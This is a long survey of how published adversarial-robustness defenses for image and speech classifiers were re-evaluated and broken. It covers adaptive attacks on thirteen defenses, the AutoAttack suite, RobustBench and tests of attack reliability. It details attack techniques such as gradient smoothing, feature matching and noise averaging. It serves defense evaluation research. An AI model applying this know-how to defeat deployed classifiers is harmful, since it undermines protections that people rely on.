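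Some of the designers could not have read the guidelines before submitting their papers, because the guidelines came out in February 2019. The Fourier transform paper appeared at NeurIPS 2018, and ICLR had accepted the temporal dependency paper by the end of that year. The four ICML 2019 papers were due in January 2019, and one of them, on generative classifiers, had been online since February 2018. Their designers could still have revised the papers before the conference, but had already planned and run the main experiments.

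The other seven defenses appeared in NeurIPS 2019 and ICLR 2020 papers submitted after the guidelines came out, and all seven failed too. Four of the thirteen papers had no explicit adaptive test, which the guidelines call the most important step, and three of those four are in this later group. The group's other four papers did include such a test, but the figures they reported were still far too high.

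### Hard losses and wrong losses

The attacks in the study follow one general rule, which is to keep them simple. Tramèr and colleagues started with something close to plain gradient descent and added complications only when it failed, because it is easier to find out why a simple attack is not working. They also list six themes that recur across the thirteen defenses:

- attack the whole defense, including any processing of the input
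- find the components that matter and aim at those
- choose an objective that makes the attack easier
- use a consistent loss
- try different search methods, with enough steps and repetitions
- if the defense includes adversarial training, train it against a strong adaptive attack

Consistency is the least obvious of these. Earlier re-evaluations attributed many failures to losses that were hard to optimise, for example because gradients vanish and the search gets stuck. Tramèr and colleagues consider an inconsistent loss a "deeper issue", because even a perfect optimiser cannot correct for it.

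Asymmetrical adversarial training provides a clear case. It has one detector for each class, and in one version the model predicts whichever class has the highest detector score and rejects the input if that score is too low. The designers' adaptive attack maximised the highest score among the wrong classes, which sounds reasonable. But suppose that a photograph of a cat scores 2 for "cat" and 1 for "dog", and that the attacker can make either of these changes:

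| | Cat score | Dog score | Designers' loss | Dog score minus cat score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change A | 5 | 4 | 4 | −1 | cat |
| Change B | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 | dog |

The designers' loss favours change A, which leaves the prediction correct. Subtracting the cat score fixes this. Tramèr and colleagues targeted each wrong class in turn, maximising the gap between its score and the highest other score. Once the target class had the highest score, they raised that score further so that the model would not reject the input. This attack cut accuracy from 55% to 37%.

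In the other version, an ordinary classifier makes the prediction and only the detector for the predicted class checks it. The original attack fooled the classifier and also raised the highest score among all the wrong classes' detectors. If the classifier predicts "dog", raising the "horse" detector's score wastes perturbation budget. An attack that targeted the same class in both the classifier and the detector cut accuracy from 30% to 11%.

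If a loss is hard to optimise, the search may fluctuate or stall, and more steps or a better gradient can help. With an inconsistent loss, the search can converge smoothly and doubling the steps may change nothing, so the convergence tests in the 2019 guidelines do not detect the problem. Removing the limit on the perturbation is a better test. In the cat example, an attacker without that limit could keep raising both scores and never change the prediction.

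That test exposed a problem with the evaluation of the temporal dependency defense, which protects speech recognition. The defense transcribes the beginning of a recording separately and checks that the result matches the beginning of the full transcript. Its designers tried three kinds of adaptive attack. One was very close to the attack that later worked, but it sometimes failed even when it could change the recording without limit. Since an attacker with that freedom can replace the recording entirely, Tramèr and colleagues were confident that the attack contained an error.

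Their own version of the attack pushed the full transcript towards a chosen sentence and the partial transcript towards the beginning of that sentence. Basing the partial target on the chosen sentence, rather than on the model's current transcription, kept the two goals from conflicting during the search. The attack succeeded every time. The defense's designers had not released their attack code, so nobody could establish exactly where their attack went wrong.

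An attack can succeed even when its loss function is inconsistent. EMPIR takes a majority vote of three models, so an attacker needs to fool only two. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged the three models' probabilities and attacked the average. They knew this loss was inconsistent, because it also rewards changing the third model's output, but they tried it before building anything better. It reduced EMPIR's accuracy to 1.5%.

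### k-Winners-Take-All

Most defenses that mask gradients do so by accident, but the one in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (Xiao, Zhong and Zheng, 2019) was designed to. It replaces the ReLU units in a network with a function that keeps the k largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. In the version with the strongest results, k is a tenth of the layer's size.

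A tiny change to the image can replace one of the top k values with another, which makes the layer's output jump. Xiao and colleagues proved that, in a sufficiently wide layer with random weights, even small changes to the input are very likely to alter which values are kept. The gradient is undefined at each jump, and between jumps it describes the layer's behavior only within a very small region.

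They knew that Athalye and colleagues had broken earlier defenses that hid their gradients, but argued that this one was different. BPDA requires a smooth approximation of the troublesome component, and they knew of none. Even if one existed, they argued, the attacker would have to use it in every layer, and its errors would accumulate until the gradient was useless.

Their tests on CIFAR-10 seemed to support this. With ordinary training, the network kept 13.1% accuracy under the most damaging attack, while a ReLU network fell to 0%. With adversarial training, it kept 50.7%, compared with 43.6% for ReLU. The 50.7% figure comes from Xiao and colleagues' table; Tramèr and colleagues cite 50.0%.

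Xiao and colleagues also checked whether black-box attacks did more damage than white-box ones, which is a known sign of gradient masking. They made adversarial examples on other networks, including a separately trained copy of the defended one, and transferred them to the defended network. The transferred examples did less damage than the white-box attacks, so the researchers concluded that the sign was absent.

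Testing the defense with attacks transferred from a separately trained copy was sensible, but these attacks are weak. Two networks with the same architecture can develop quite different internal representations if their training starts from different random parameters. According to Tramèr and colleagues, even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half of the time, so they can hardly refute a claim of about 50% accuracy. Xiao and colleagues called this transfer the strongest black-box attack, but they didn't run any black-box attacks that query the defended network directly. They also ran their attacks for only 20 to 40 steps, did not repeat them from different starting points, and published no plot of accuracy against the perturbation budget.

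Tramèr and colleagues first tried running PGD for 400 steps instead of 40. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. They then plotted the loss along a random direction from an image. Even when the image changed by no more than 0.1%, the loss stayed roughly level for short stretches and jumped between them.

A simplified example shows why the gradient helps so little. Suppose a score rises by 0.5 over each stretch of length 0.01 and then suddenly drops by 1. Its gradient is +50 almost everywhere, yet over longer distances the score falls by 50 per unit. An attacker who follows the gradient therefore goes the wrong way, but could see the downward trend by comparing the score at two points much further apart than 0.01.

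The successful attack used the same idea. At each step, the researchers estimated a smoothed gradient by comparing the model's outputs on 20,000 small perturbations of the image, spread over a region about as wide as the perturbation budget. After 100 steps, accuracy was 0% for the ordinary network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. Because the attack smooths the network's output as a whole, it needs no approximation for each layer, and the argument about accumulating errors does not apply.

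An adversarially trained ReLU network would have been far more robust. Xiao and colleagues trained their network on gradient-based attacks, which rarely found its weaknesses, so the network had little chance to learn from them.

### The Odds are Odd

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, proposed a detector based on the idea that random noise partly undoes an adversarial change. The detector adds noise to an image many times and watches the network's logits. Let M(x) be the predicted class's lead over some other class on image x. Leaving out a normalisation step, the detector computes

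M(x) − E[M(x + δ)]

where δ is random noise and E is the average over many draws. This is the amount by which noise shrinks the lead. If it exceeds a threshold for any other class, the detector flags the image.

On CIFAR-10, the detector caught 99.1% of plain PGD attacks and wrongly flagged 0.2% of unaltered images. For an adaptive test, Roth and colleagues averaged PGD's loss over 100 noisy copies of each image so that the misclassification would survive the noise. They took this approach from Carlini and Wagner's 2017 attack on the dropout detector. They also tried differentiating through the detector's statistic, but that worked less well. Against the best of these attacks, the detector caught 71.4% of adversarial examples and wrongly flagged 4.5% of unaltered images.

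Roth and colleagues wrote that even an attacker who knew about the defense could not evade the detector, but by their own figures more than a quarter of the adaptive attacks succeeded. Still, they had used an attack that defeated a similar detector 98% of the time, and Tramèr and colleagues found no clear red flags in their paper.

Breaking the statistic into its two terms explains what went wrong. An image can have a high value because noise often changes the prediction, or because the model was abnormally confident in the prediction to begin with. Suppose that the threshold is 5 and consider these invented leads:

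| Image | Lead without noise | Average lead with noise | Shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photograph | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Smallest change that causes an error | 0.5 | −8 | 8.5 |
| Plain PGD | 40 | 15 | 25 |
| PGD averaged over noise | 60 | 50 | 10 |

Attacks that search for the smallest possible change, such as Carlini and Wagner's, stop just past the boundary between two classes, where noise easily reverses the result. PGD continues well past the boundary and makes the model far more confident than it is on any ordinary photograph. Averaging over noise makes the wrong answer stable but doesn't limit the confidence, so the detector still catches many of the images. The attack's loss was inconsistent because it kept rewarding greater confidence even when that made detection more likely.

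Tramèr and colleagues changed the goal. They picked an unaltered image from another class and used PGD to make the attacked image's logits match that image's logits as closely as possible, by minimising

‖z(x′) − z(x*)‖²

where z gives the logits, x′ is the attacked image and x* the unaltered image from the other class. The attacked image then gets a wrong label with ordinary confidence. This always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of the images. A more elaborate version of the detector, with ten sources of noise, caught 10%. When the researchers also averaged the new loss over the noise, detection fell to 0%, which is below the rate at which the detector flags unaltered photographs.

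Roth and colleagues had therefore used the right technique for handling randomness but the wrong objective. Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran had already published a very similar attack in *Are Odds Really Odd?* (2019), working independently of Tramèr and colleagues, so the weakness was not especially hard to find. Tramèr and colleagues left open whether the attack would also succeed if the detector protected an adversarially trained network, where matching another image's logits is harder.

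### Defenses with many parts

An attacker has more to work out when a defense has several components, but may need only one weak component to break it. The generative classifiers in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* (2018), by Li, Bradshaw and Sharma, are an example. For each class, the model encodes the image as random hidden variables, reconstructs the image and the label from them, and combines four terms into a score. It repeats this for ten random draws, and a detector then rejects images with an unusual pattern of class probabilities.

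Using more PGD steps and more random draws did not improve the attack on this model. Tramèr and colleagues then tried random noise, and after a few thousand attempts per image the MNIST model's accuracy fell below 50%. This worked because the model's scores varied so much between runs that it misclassified even unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time. An attacker could resubmit the same image until the model got it wrong.

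To find a more reliable attack, the researchers compared the four terms and found that only one differed much between classes. Running PGD on that term alone, with 100 random draws instead of ten, reduced accuracy to below 5% on both datasets. The detector detected 10% of these images on CIFAR-10 and 20% on MNIST.

The attackers first tried to evade the detector by optimising its statistic directly, which was slow and did not work. Then they noticed that the CIFAR-10 model worked on features from an ordinary pre-trained network rather than on the image itself. If an attacked image has nearly the same features as a photograph of another class, everything computed from those features will look normal too. Matching the features fooled both the classifier and the detector every time.

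ME-Net had a much more careful evaluation. *ME-Net* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) treats an image as a matrix of numbers. Photographs have a lot of large-scale structure, so their matrices are close to low-rank, meaning a few simple patterns account for most of the content. ME-Net deletes pixels at random, which should disrupt an adversarial change, and then restores the overall structure with matrix estimation, a family of methods for filling in missing entries. The designers trained the network on images processed the same way.

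Matrix estimation has no convenient gradient, so Yang and colleagues attacked ME-Net with BPDA, using the identity function as the approximation. They ran the attack for 1,000 steps, far more than most designers use. ME-Net kept 40.8% accuracy without adversarial training and 52.8% with it, while ordinary adversarial training on the same architecture kept 45.0%. Yang and colleagues also designed two adaptive attacks. One attacked the reconstructed image and applied the resulting change to the original, and the other restricted the change to the image's main structure.

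| Attack | ME-Net alone | With adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA | 40.8% | 52.8% |
| Attack on the reconstructed image | 41.5% | 62.5% |
| Attack on the main structure | 64.9% | 74.7% |

Both adaptive attacks in the last two rows did worse than BPDA, the attack they were based on, so the adaptations had weakened it. Yang and colleagues took these results as evidence that ME-Net resisted adaptive attacks. Their evaluation also did not handle randomness properly. ME-Net deletes different pixels every time, and the attack followed a gradient from a single random draw at each step. They restarted the attack from different points, but this does not remove the noise that the random draw adds to the gradient.

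Yang and colleagues reported 51.9% accuracy with adversarial training for a version of ME-Net that uses a faster reconstruction method. Tramèr and colleagues reproduced the original attack on this version with 200 steps of BPDA, and measured 35% for the ordinary model and 50% for the adversarially trained one. When they averaged the gradient over 40 random deletions at each step, which just adds EOT to BPDA, accuracy fell to 15% and 32%. The same attack reduced the ordinary model's accuracy to 13% with the slower, more accurate reconstruction method.

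They tried several ideas but could not find a stronger attack. For CIFAR-10 images, the faster method reconstructed so little that its output looked much like the image with the pixels still missing. This weakened the case for using the identity function, but treating the deletion step more exactly gave a slightly worse attack. Finally, they removed the processing and attacked the network alone, but still could not get its accuracy below 10%. Training on damaged and reconstructed images had apparently made the network somewhat robust, as Yang and colleagues had hoped.

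Tramèr and colleagues could not test the published figure of 52.8% for adversarial training with the slower reconstruction method, because training takes about ten years of processor time and they could not obtain a trained model. Given how the other three models did, it would be surprising if that figure held up.

### Was the fault methodological?

Athalye and colleagues had to invent BPDA to break the defenses of 2018. Tramèr and colleagues say they needed only techniques already in the literature, and conclude that the problem with defense evaluations is "methodological rather than technical". In other words, the defenses' designers had the tools they needed but did not use them well.

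Most of the individual cases support this. EOT was already available to the designers of ME-Net, and the technique of matching one image's internal representation to another's dates from 2016. An existing attack that changes as few pixels as possible worked against the Fourier transform defense once the researchers ran it on the processing and the classifier together. This took only a little programming because every step of the processing was already differentiable.

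The mistake in evaluating the ensemble diversity defense was even simpler. Its designers had run PGD for ten steps, each a tenth of the maximum perturbation, so an attack starting from the original input could reach that maximum only if every step went in the same direction. Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%, increasing the number of steps to 250 cut it to 10%, and repeating the attack three times cut it to 7%. The researchers used a newer attack, unavailable when the defense was published, only for the final drop from 7% to 0%.

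According to Tramèr and colleagues, at least eight of the thirteen original papers also contained results that should have worried the defenses' designers. Two examples are the weak adaptive attacks on ME-Net and the failed unlimited attacks on the speech detector. The designers of the Fourier transform defense claimed high accuracy with 55 pixels of an MNIST digit changed, although changing 25 can be enough to make people read a different digit. For mixup inference, an attack that supposedly accounted for the defense did little better than one that ignored it. In the code, the attack averaged several finished adversarial examples, each from an ineffective attack, when it should have averaged the gradients at each step.

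The error-correcting codes paper went further and included one of the recommended sanity tests, but it presented a failure as a pass, which shows the limits of a checklist. The test was a plot of accuracy against the perturbation budget. It showed nearly 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5, where the true figure cannot be higher than about 10%. Yet the paper called the plot "crucial evidence" that the defense did not rely on gradient masking, because accuracy fell quickly as the budget grew.

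Some of the faults were technical in the ordinary sense, though. The error-correcting codes program applied a series of exponentials and logarithms that nearly cancel on paper but destroy the gradient in a computer's limited-precision arithmetic. Removing these operations and using a better-behaved loss took accuracy from 57% to below 20%, before any further refinement. In "Turning a weakness into a strength", the designers' version of PGD left out the sign function, so its steps became tiny whenever the model was confident. The defense itself used the same code to measure how far an image was from being misclassified, and may have been weaker as a result. (The designers told Tramèr and colleagues that they had meant to leave it out.)

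Evaluators also need to know which tools to use. Tramèr and colleagues were among the most experienced attackers in the field, but they still hit several dead ends with ME-Net and the generative classifiers. No single strategy would have broken all thirteen defenses, which is one reason they argue that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. "Methodological" is a fair description if it includes this kind of skill, but it would be unfair to infer that the designers were merely careless. Asymmetrical adversarial training was a simple defense, and its designers used a sensible adaptive attack and provided extra evidence of robustness, but they chose one term in a loss function badly.

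Tramèr and colleagues noticed that designers often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defense, as Roth and colleagues did, without working out what the new defense required. They suspect that papers on attacks are partly to blame, since these usually present only the version that worked, not how the attackers found it, but they did not survey the designers. In their own study, they therefore included their first impressions, wrong hypotheses and failed attempts for each defense, and asked readers not to copy the thirteen attacks as templates. They point out that, for any particular attack, someone can build a defense that stops it but is still not robust.

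## Standard attack suites and tests of the attack itself, 2020 to 2022

Tramèr and colleagues thought nobody could automate adaptive attacks, but Croce and Hein (2020) automated what they could in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. They had noticed that even designers who tried to follow the 2019 guidelines sometimes got their evaluations wrong, and they blamed the lack of a test that works without someone tuning it for each new defense. They built AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks with fixed settings, to be the minimum test for any new defense. They did not claim it was the ultimate attack.

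### The four attacks

Two of the attacks are versions of PGD that set their own step size. With ordinary PGD, the tester has to choose a step size, and the result depends heavily on that choice. Auto-PGD, or APGD, starts with a step of 2ε, which is wide enough to cross the whole budget. Under the ℓ∞ rule, each step is

z = Proj( xₜ + η · sign(∇L(f(xₜ), y)) )

xₜ₊₁ = Proj( xₜ + 0.75 · (z − xₜ) + 0.25 · (xₜ − xₜ₋₁) )

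The upper line is a normal PGD step of size η. The lower line mixes in a quarter of the previous move, so the search keeps some of its earlier direction.

In a run of 100 steps, APGD checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss. It also halves the step size if the best loss has not improved since the last check and that check left the step size unchanged. After halving, the search returns to the best point it has found. The large early steps explore the allowed perturbations, and the smaller later steps refine the result.

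The two versions use different losses. One uses cross-entropy, which is −log of the probability the model assigns to the correct class. Its gradient can vanish when the logits are very large, as happened with defensive distillation. Multiplying every logit by the same constant can make the gradient vanish without changing any prediction.

The other version uses a loss that such scaling cannot affect, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

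DLR = −( z_y − highest wrong logit ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ )

Here z_y is the logit of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. If a photograph of a cat gets logits of 10 for "cat", 8 for "dog" and 4 for "horse", the DLR is −(10 − 8)/(10 − 4), or about −0.33. Multiplying all the logits by 100 doesn't change it. The DLR is positive only when a wrong class has the highest logit.

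AutoAttack uses a targeted form of the DLR loss and targets each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn, which covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10. Against one defense, these nine runs cut accuracy to 35.93%, while five untargeted runs with DLR left it at 48.41%.

The choice of loss mattered more than the step size. On 43 models, the best fixed-step version of PGD with cross-entropy left an average accuracy of 54.84%, and APGD with the same loss left 54.00%. Switching APGD to the untargeted DLR loss lowered the average to 48.53%.

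The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong class, and it succeeds if that change fits within the budget. At each step it treats the boundary between the correct class and the chosen one as flat. FAB relies on gradients, but Croce and Hein found that it often works on models that mask them. The last attack, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It makes random changes to square patches of the image and uses the model's output scores to decide which changes to keep, for up to 5,000 queries.

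AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of its four attacks breaks it, which is the per-example rule from the 2019 guidelines. Using different attacks matters because most of them sometimes fail badly. On one CIFAR-10 model, APGD with cross-entropy left 89.48% accuracy, while APGD with targeted DLR left 0%. APGD with targeted DLR was the most reliable of the four and never fell more than 12 percentage points short of the best single attack.

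### How far the published figures fell

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. Of these models, 49 use no random numbers, and AutoAttack measured lower accuracy than published for all but one of them. The accuracy was more than 10 points lower for 13 models, and more than 30 points lower for eight of those. For the one exception, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of the published figure, which the model's designers had obtained by restarting PGD 180 times.

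These are some of the results on CIFAR-10, all at a budget of 8/255 or 0.031:

| Defense | Published accuracy | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 47.04% | 44.04% |
| TRADES, adversarial training with a different loss | 56.43% | 53.08% |
| Adversarial training with extra unlabelled images | 62.5% | 59.53% |
| Feature scattering-based adversarial training | 60.6% | 36.64% |
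| Adversarial interpolation training | 68.7% | 36.45% |
| Bilateral adversarial training (the higher of two claims) | 66.9% | 26.93% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 52.4% | 18.50% |
| Restricting the hidden space | 32.32% | 0.28% |

Ordinary adversarial training and its close variants lost about three points each. But three of the defenses that fell furthest also have "adversarial training" or "adversarial interpolation training" in their names, and they proved less robust than the original method they were meant to improve. APGD with cross-entropy left the accuracy of each above its published figure, and the other attacks then lowered it by 25 points or more. Even a careful evaluation with cross-entropy PGD could therefore have produced a badly inflated number for these defenses.

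Croce and Hein also adapted AutoAttack for six randomised models. They averaged each gradient over 20 random draws, as EOT does, left out FAB, and changed Square Attack to evaluate each change by its average effect. They tested some of the models at two perturbation budgets, which gave nine results in total. Robust accuracy was lower than the published figure in all nine, and by more than 10 percentage points in seven.

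AutoAttack and the adaptive attacks of Tramèr and colleagues were tested on at least three of the same defenses, so their results can be roughly compared. Both reduced the softmax defense's accuracy to almost zero. For ME-Net without adversarial training, accuracy was 18.2% under AutoAttack and 13% under the adaptive attack. With adversarial training, it was 26.3% and 32% respectively, though perhaps on different versions of the model. AutoAttack did much worse than the adaptive attack on k-Winners-Take-All, leaving accuracy at 18.50% rather than 0.16%, again possibly on a different network.

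AutoAttack would have caught most of the large errors in this sample with little effort. The sample includes only defenses whose designers supplied a model or code. Several designers did not reply or had nothing to share, so the sample may make the field look slightly better than it is.

### RobustBench and the claims that held up

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) made AutoAttack the standard test for a public leaderboard. Designers submit a model with a public paper, and the organisers run the attacks themselves. If another attack reduces the model's accuracy more than AutoAttack does, the leaderboard shows that lower accuracy as well.

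RobustBench accepts a classifier only if it

- has gradients that are generally not zero
- gives the same output every time for the same input
- does not run an optimisation loop for each input

The first condition excludes thermometer encoding, the second excludes ME-Net, and the third excludes Defense-GAN. Other researchers had already shown that all three defenses were weaker than claimed. Croce and colleagues argue that defenses that don't meet these conditions usually make gradient-based attacks harder without adding much robustness, and that no standard test works reliably on them. They concede that the conditions may bias the leaderboard and say they will drop them if good standard tests appear.

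AutoAttack can overestimate the robustness of even a model that meets the conditions, so the organisers added a warning. It appears when Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have finished, which is a familiar sign of gradient masking. They added it because of the k-Winners-Take-All network, whose accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40% when Square Attack was run from 30 random starts instead of one. AutoAttack had shown that the network's published accuracy was inflated, but its own estimate was still well above the true value.

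The leaderboard also gives a fairly clean record of progress, since every entry is tested against the same attacks. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the 2017 model by Mądry and colleagues keeps 44.04% accuracy under attack. The leading model kept 65.87% in late 2020 and 66.56% in March 2021. Ecosyste.ms' *robustbench*, an index page that reproduces the project's documentation, has entries up to 2024 and lists a leading model with 73.71%. That model classifies 93.68% of unaltered images correctly, about one point less than an ordinary network, which keeps 0% under attack. The leading figures are 42.66% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, and 59.68% on ImageNet at the smaller budget of 4/255.

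In the first edition of the RobustBench paper, the best entries were all variants of PGD adversarial training, improved by extra data and by changes such as stopping training earlier. The robustness claims that survived therefore came largely from one method, which researchers refined over several years. As far as anyone has measured, the progress is real but slow, and the leading CIFAR-10 model still fails on more than a quarter of images under changes people can barely see.

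An AutoAttack figure can still be too high. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, took leading adversarially trained models and added an operation that removes small variations in the networks' internal features. They reported record AutoAttack accuracy on three datasets. The documentation copied by Ecosyste.ms lists what appear to be the same models with lower figures:

| Data | Without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, as published | With MeanSparse, as listed |
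|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| ImageNet | 59.56% | 62.12% | 58.92% |

All three models score slightly worse with the addition in the listed figures. The documentation does not explain why. A stronger attack is a likely reason, since RobustBench's policy is to show the best known upper bound, but a change in the test set-up could also have lowered the numbers.

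Some critics thought AutoAttack was too strong. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that at a perturbation budget of 8/255 the suite changes images so much that even simple detectors catch almost all of them, so such attacks would rarely succeed in practice. This is a fair criticism of the budget's realism, but it is weak evidence that a detector would protect anyone, because AutoAttack is not designed to avoid detection.

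### Defenses that adapt at test time

The entry conditions describe most of the defense features that a fixed suite handles badly. Detectors are also difficult because an attack must evade the detector as well as fool the classifier, and none of AutoAttack's losses includes that second goal. Around 2021, many designers proposed defenses that run their own optimisation on each input, and these combine several of the difficulties.

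*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) re-evaluated nine such defenses. Some purify the input before an ordinary network classifies it, and others adjust the network's parameters or internal activations for each input. The table lists each defense by its first designer's surname, and the last column shows the accuracy of the underlying network without the defense. All figures are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, except Chen's, which are at 2/255.

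| Defense | What it does for each input | Running time | Published | Re-evaluated | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang | passes features through a differential equation | 2× | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| Chen | corrects the activations in each layer | 59× | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| Wu | optimises the input, with added noise | 46× | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Alfarra | optimises the input for a hand-designed goal | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
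| Shi | optimises the input for a self-supervised goal | 518× | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| Qian | takes one optimisation step on the input | 4× | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| Hwang | purifies the input with a separate network | 40× | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Mao | purifies the input with the help of other images | 407× | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| Yoon | purifies the input with a generative model | 176× | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% |

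All nine published figures were too high, by about 5 to 52 points. Four defenses (Kang, Wu, Hwang and Mao) made an already robust network weaker, and Alfarra's made no difference. Yoon's raised an undefended network from 0% to 33.7%, but ordinary adversarial training achieves more without the extra running time.

That running time also makes the defenses hard to test. If one classification takes 500 times as long, so does every step of an attack. BPDA with the identity function works less well when the defense changes the input over many steps, because the defense's output may no longer resemble its input. An attacker can sometimes compute the gradient through all of the defense's steps, but it may vanish or explode.

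Kang's evaluation shows that a good attack suite can still give an unreliable result. The designers ran AutoAttack directly on their defense. They also ran it on the underlying TRADES classifier and transferred the output to the defended model, which was a sensible way to get around any gradient masking. But AutoAttack returns the original image when the attack fails or the model already misclassifies the image. TRADES classifies about 85% of unaltered images correctly and withstands the attack on about 54%, so only about three in ten of the transferred images had been changed. Those images probably transferred poorly too, because AutoAttack does not try to increase the model's confidence in a wrong answer once it has found one.

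Croce and colleagues instead ran APGD on TRADES for every image, maximized three different losses, and counted an attack as successful if any of the results fooled the defended model. Transferring AutoAttack's output had left accuracy at 60.9%. The new attack cut it to 52.2%, slightly below the accuracy of TRADES without the defense. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, accuracy likewise fell from 66.8% to 58.2%, compared with 59.1% for TRADES alone.

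No single attack worked best on all nine defenses. The researchers attacked Alfarra's with RayS, which uses only the predicted label. They averaged gradients over the random choices in Yoon's defense and applied BPDA along the optimisation path of Shi's. They still considered test-time defenses a promising field and extended the 2019 checklist with advice on evaluating them.

### Whether a suite discourages adaptive attacks

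Critics of standard suites worry that designers will run AutoAttack, report the score and skip the adaptive attack. The score looks objective and takes a few lines of code to produce, while an adaptive attack may take weeks and can only make the defense look worse. A designer may even tune a defense to stop AutoAttack's four attacks in particular. RobustBench asked for adaptive evaluations partly "to prevent overadaptation of new defenses to AutoAttack".

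The RobustBench organisers have softened their position a little. In late 2020, they argued in their website's FAQ that one can estimate robustness "accurately without adaptive attacks" for models that meet the entry conditions. In the later version reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, they write "mostly without adaptive attacks" and call AutoAttack and adaptive attacks "complementary". Croce and colleagues thank the reviewers of their paper for making its discussion of the two approaches more balanced.

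A standard attack suite makes hundreds of models comparable and catches common mistakes, but testing for a weakness that the suite's designers did not foresee requires an adaptive attack. Even among accepted models, other attacks sometimes reduce accuracy slightly further. The leading model in March 2021 kept 66.58% accuracy under AutoAttack and 66.56% when the model's designers added another attack.

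Larger gaps may exist. Talluri (2026) reports in *AUTO-ART* that the Margin Decomposition attack did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defenses. This claim deserves limited weight because it is second-hand and omits the size of the improvement, and because Talluri also overstates Croce and Hein's results.

The critics are concerned about how designers use the score. RobustBench excludes randomised and test-time defenses because AutoAttack is unreliable on them, yet designers have used AutoAttack on such defenses, including Kang's and later ones based on diffusion models. Sabre's designers even cited AutoAttack results as proof that their later defense was robust to adaptive attacks. These cases show that some designers substitute AutoAttack for adaptive attacks, but not how common this is.

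### Watching the attack for signs of failure

Other researchers looked for ways to tell whether an attack had worked properly without building a better one. Pintor and colleagues, who had sorted attack failures by the step of the search at which they occur, turned their list into indicators that a program can compute while a gradient-based attack runs. The indicators flag problems such as vanishing gradients, so the tester knows roughly which part of the attack to repair.

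The indicators automate many of the checks in the 2019 guidelines, so they depend less on a designer's willingness to look for problems. But they detect only failures that leave a recognisable trace, and they apply only to attacks that follow gradients, so they cannot assess a transfer attack or a random search.

### The binarization test

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, altered each defended model so that an adversarial example was certain to exist, then checked whether the attack used by the defense's designers could find it. They compare this to checking a mathematical proof, which a reader can reject by pointing to an error on line 9, without showing that the theorem is false. Similarly, a reviewer should be able to reject a robustness evaluation without breaking the defense.

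For a normal network, the test works like this:

1. Take one test image and keep every layer of the defended network except the last. These layers turn an image into a list of numbers, its features.
2. Draw random points close to the image and well inside the perturbation budget, usually 999 of them.
3. Choose one more point at a corner of the budget, where every pixel value has changed by the full ε. This is the planted adversarial example.
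4. Train a new last layer that puts the original image and the 999 inner points in class 0 and the planted point in class 1. If it cannot separate them perfectly, skip this image.
5. Rescale the new layer so that its logits have about the same range as the old ones, and move the boundary between the classes very close to the planted point.
6. Run the designers' original attack on the new model, starting from the original image, and record whether it finds any point in class 1 within the budget.
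7. Try about as many random points as the attack used, to see how easily luck would have done the job.

Zimmermann and colleagues repeated this for 512 images from CIFAR-10 and required the attack to succeed on at least 95% of them. The test is named for the new model, which has only two classes.

The test keeps most of the defended network because the problem is usually in that part. If a layer there hides the gradient from the attack, it still does so after the last layer changes. The rescaling in step 5 also preserves problems caused by very large logits.

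In the earlier two-input example of the rounding defense, the original point is (0.5, 0.5), with a score of 0.5, and the budget is 0.2. Let the planted point be (0.3, 0.7), with a score of −0.5, and let the inner points lie within 0.1 of the original, so that none scores below 0. The new model assigns class 1 to any rounded score below −0.4. PGD without a random start still never moves, so it misses an adversarial example that the tester knows exists and fails the test. With BPDA, it reaches (0.3, 0.7) and passes.

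Detectors need two versions of the test. In the regular version, the planted point must also escape the detector. But the detector was built for a different task and may rarely reject anything here, so an attack that ignores it could still pass. In the inverted version, the planted point is one that the detector rejects, and the attack must find an input that the detector rejects. An attack that properly accounts for the detector should pass both.

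### What the test caught and missed

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of thirteen peer-reviewed defenses. Several of the defenses had appeared in the earlier re-evaluations, including thermometer encoding, k-Winners-Take-All and The Odds are Odd. Eleven of the thirteen evaluations failed the test.

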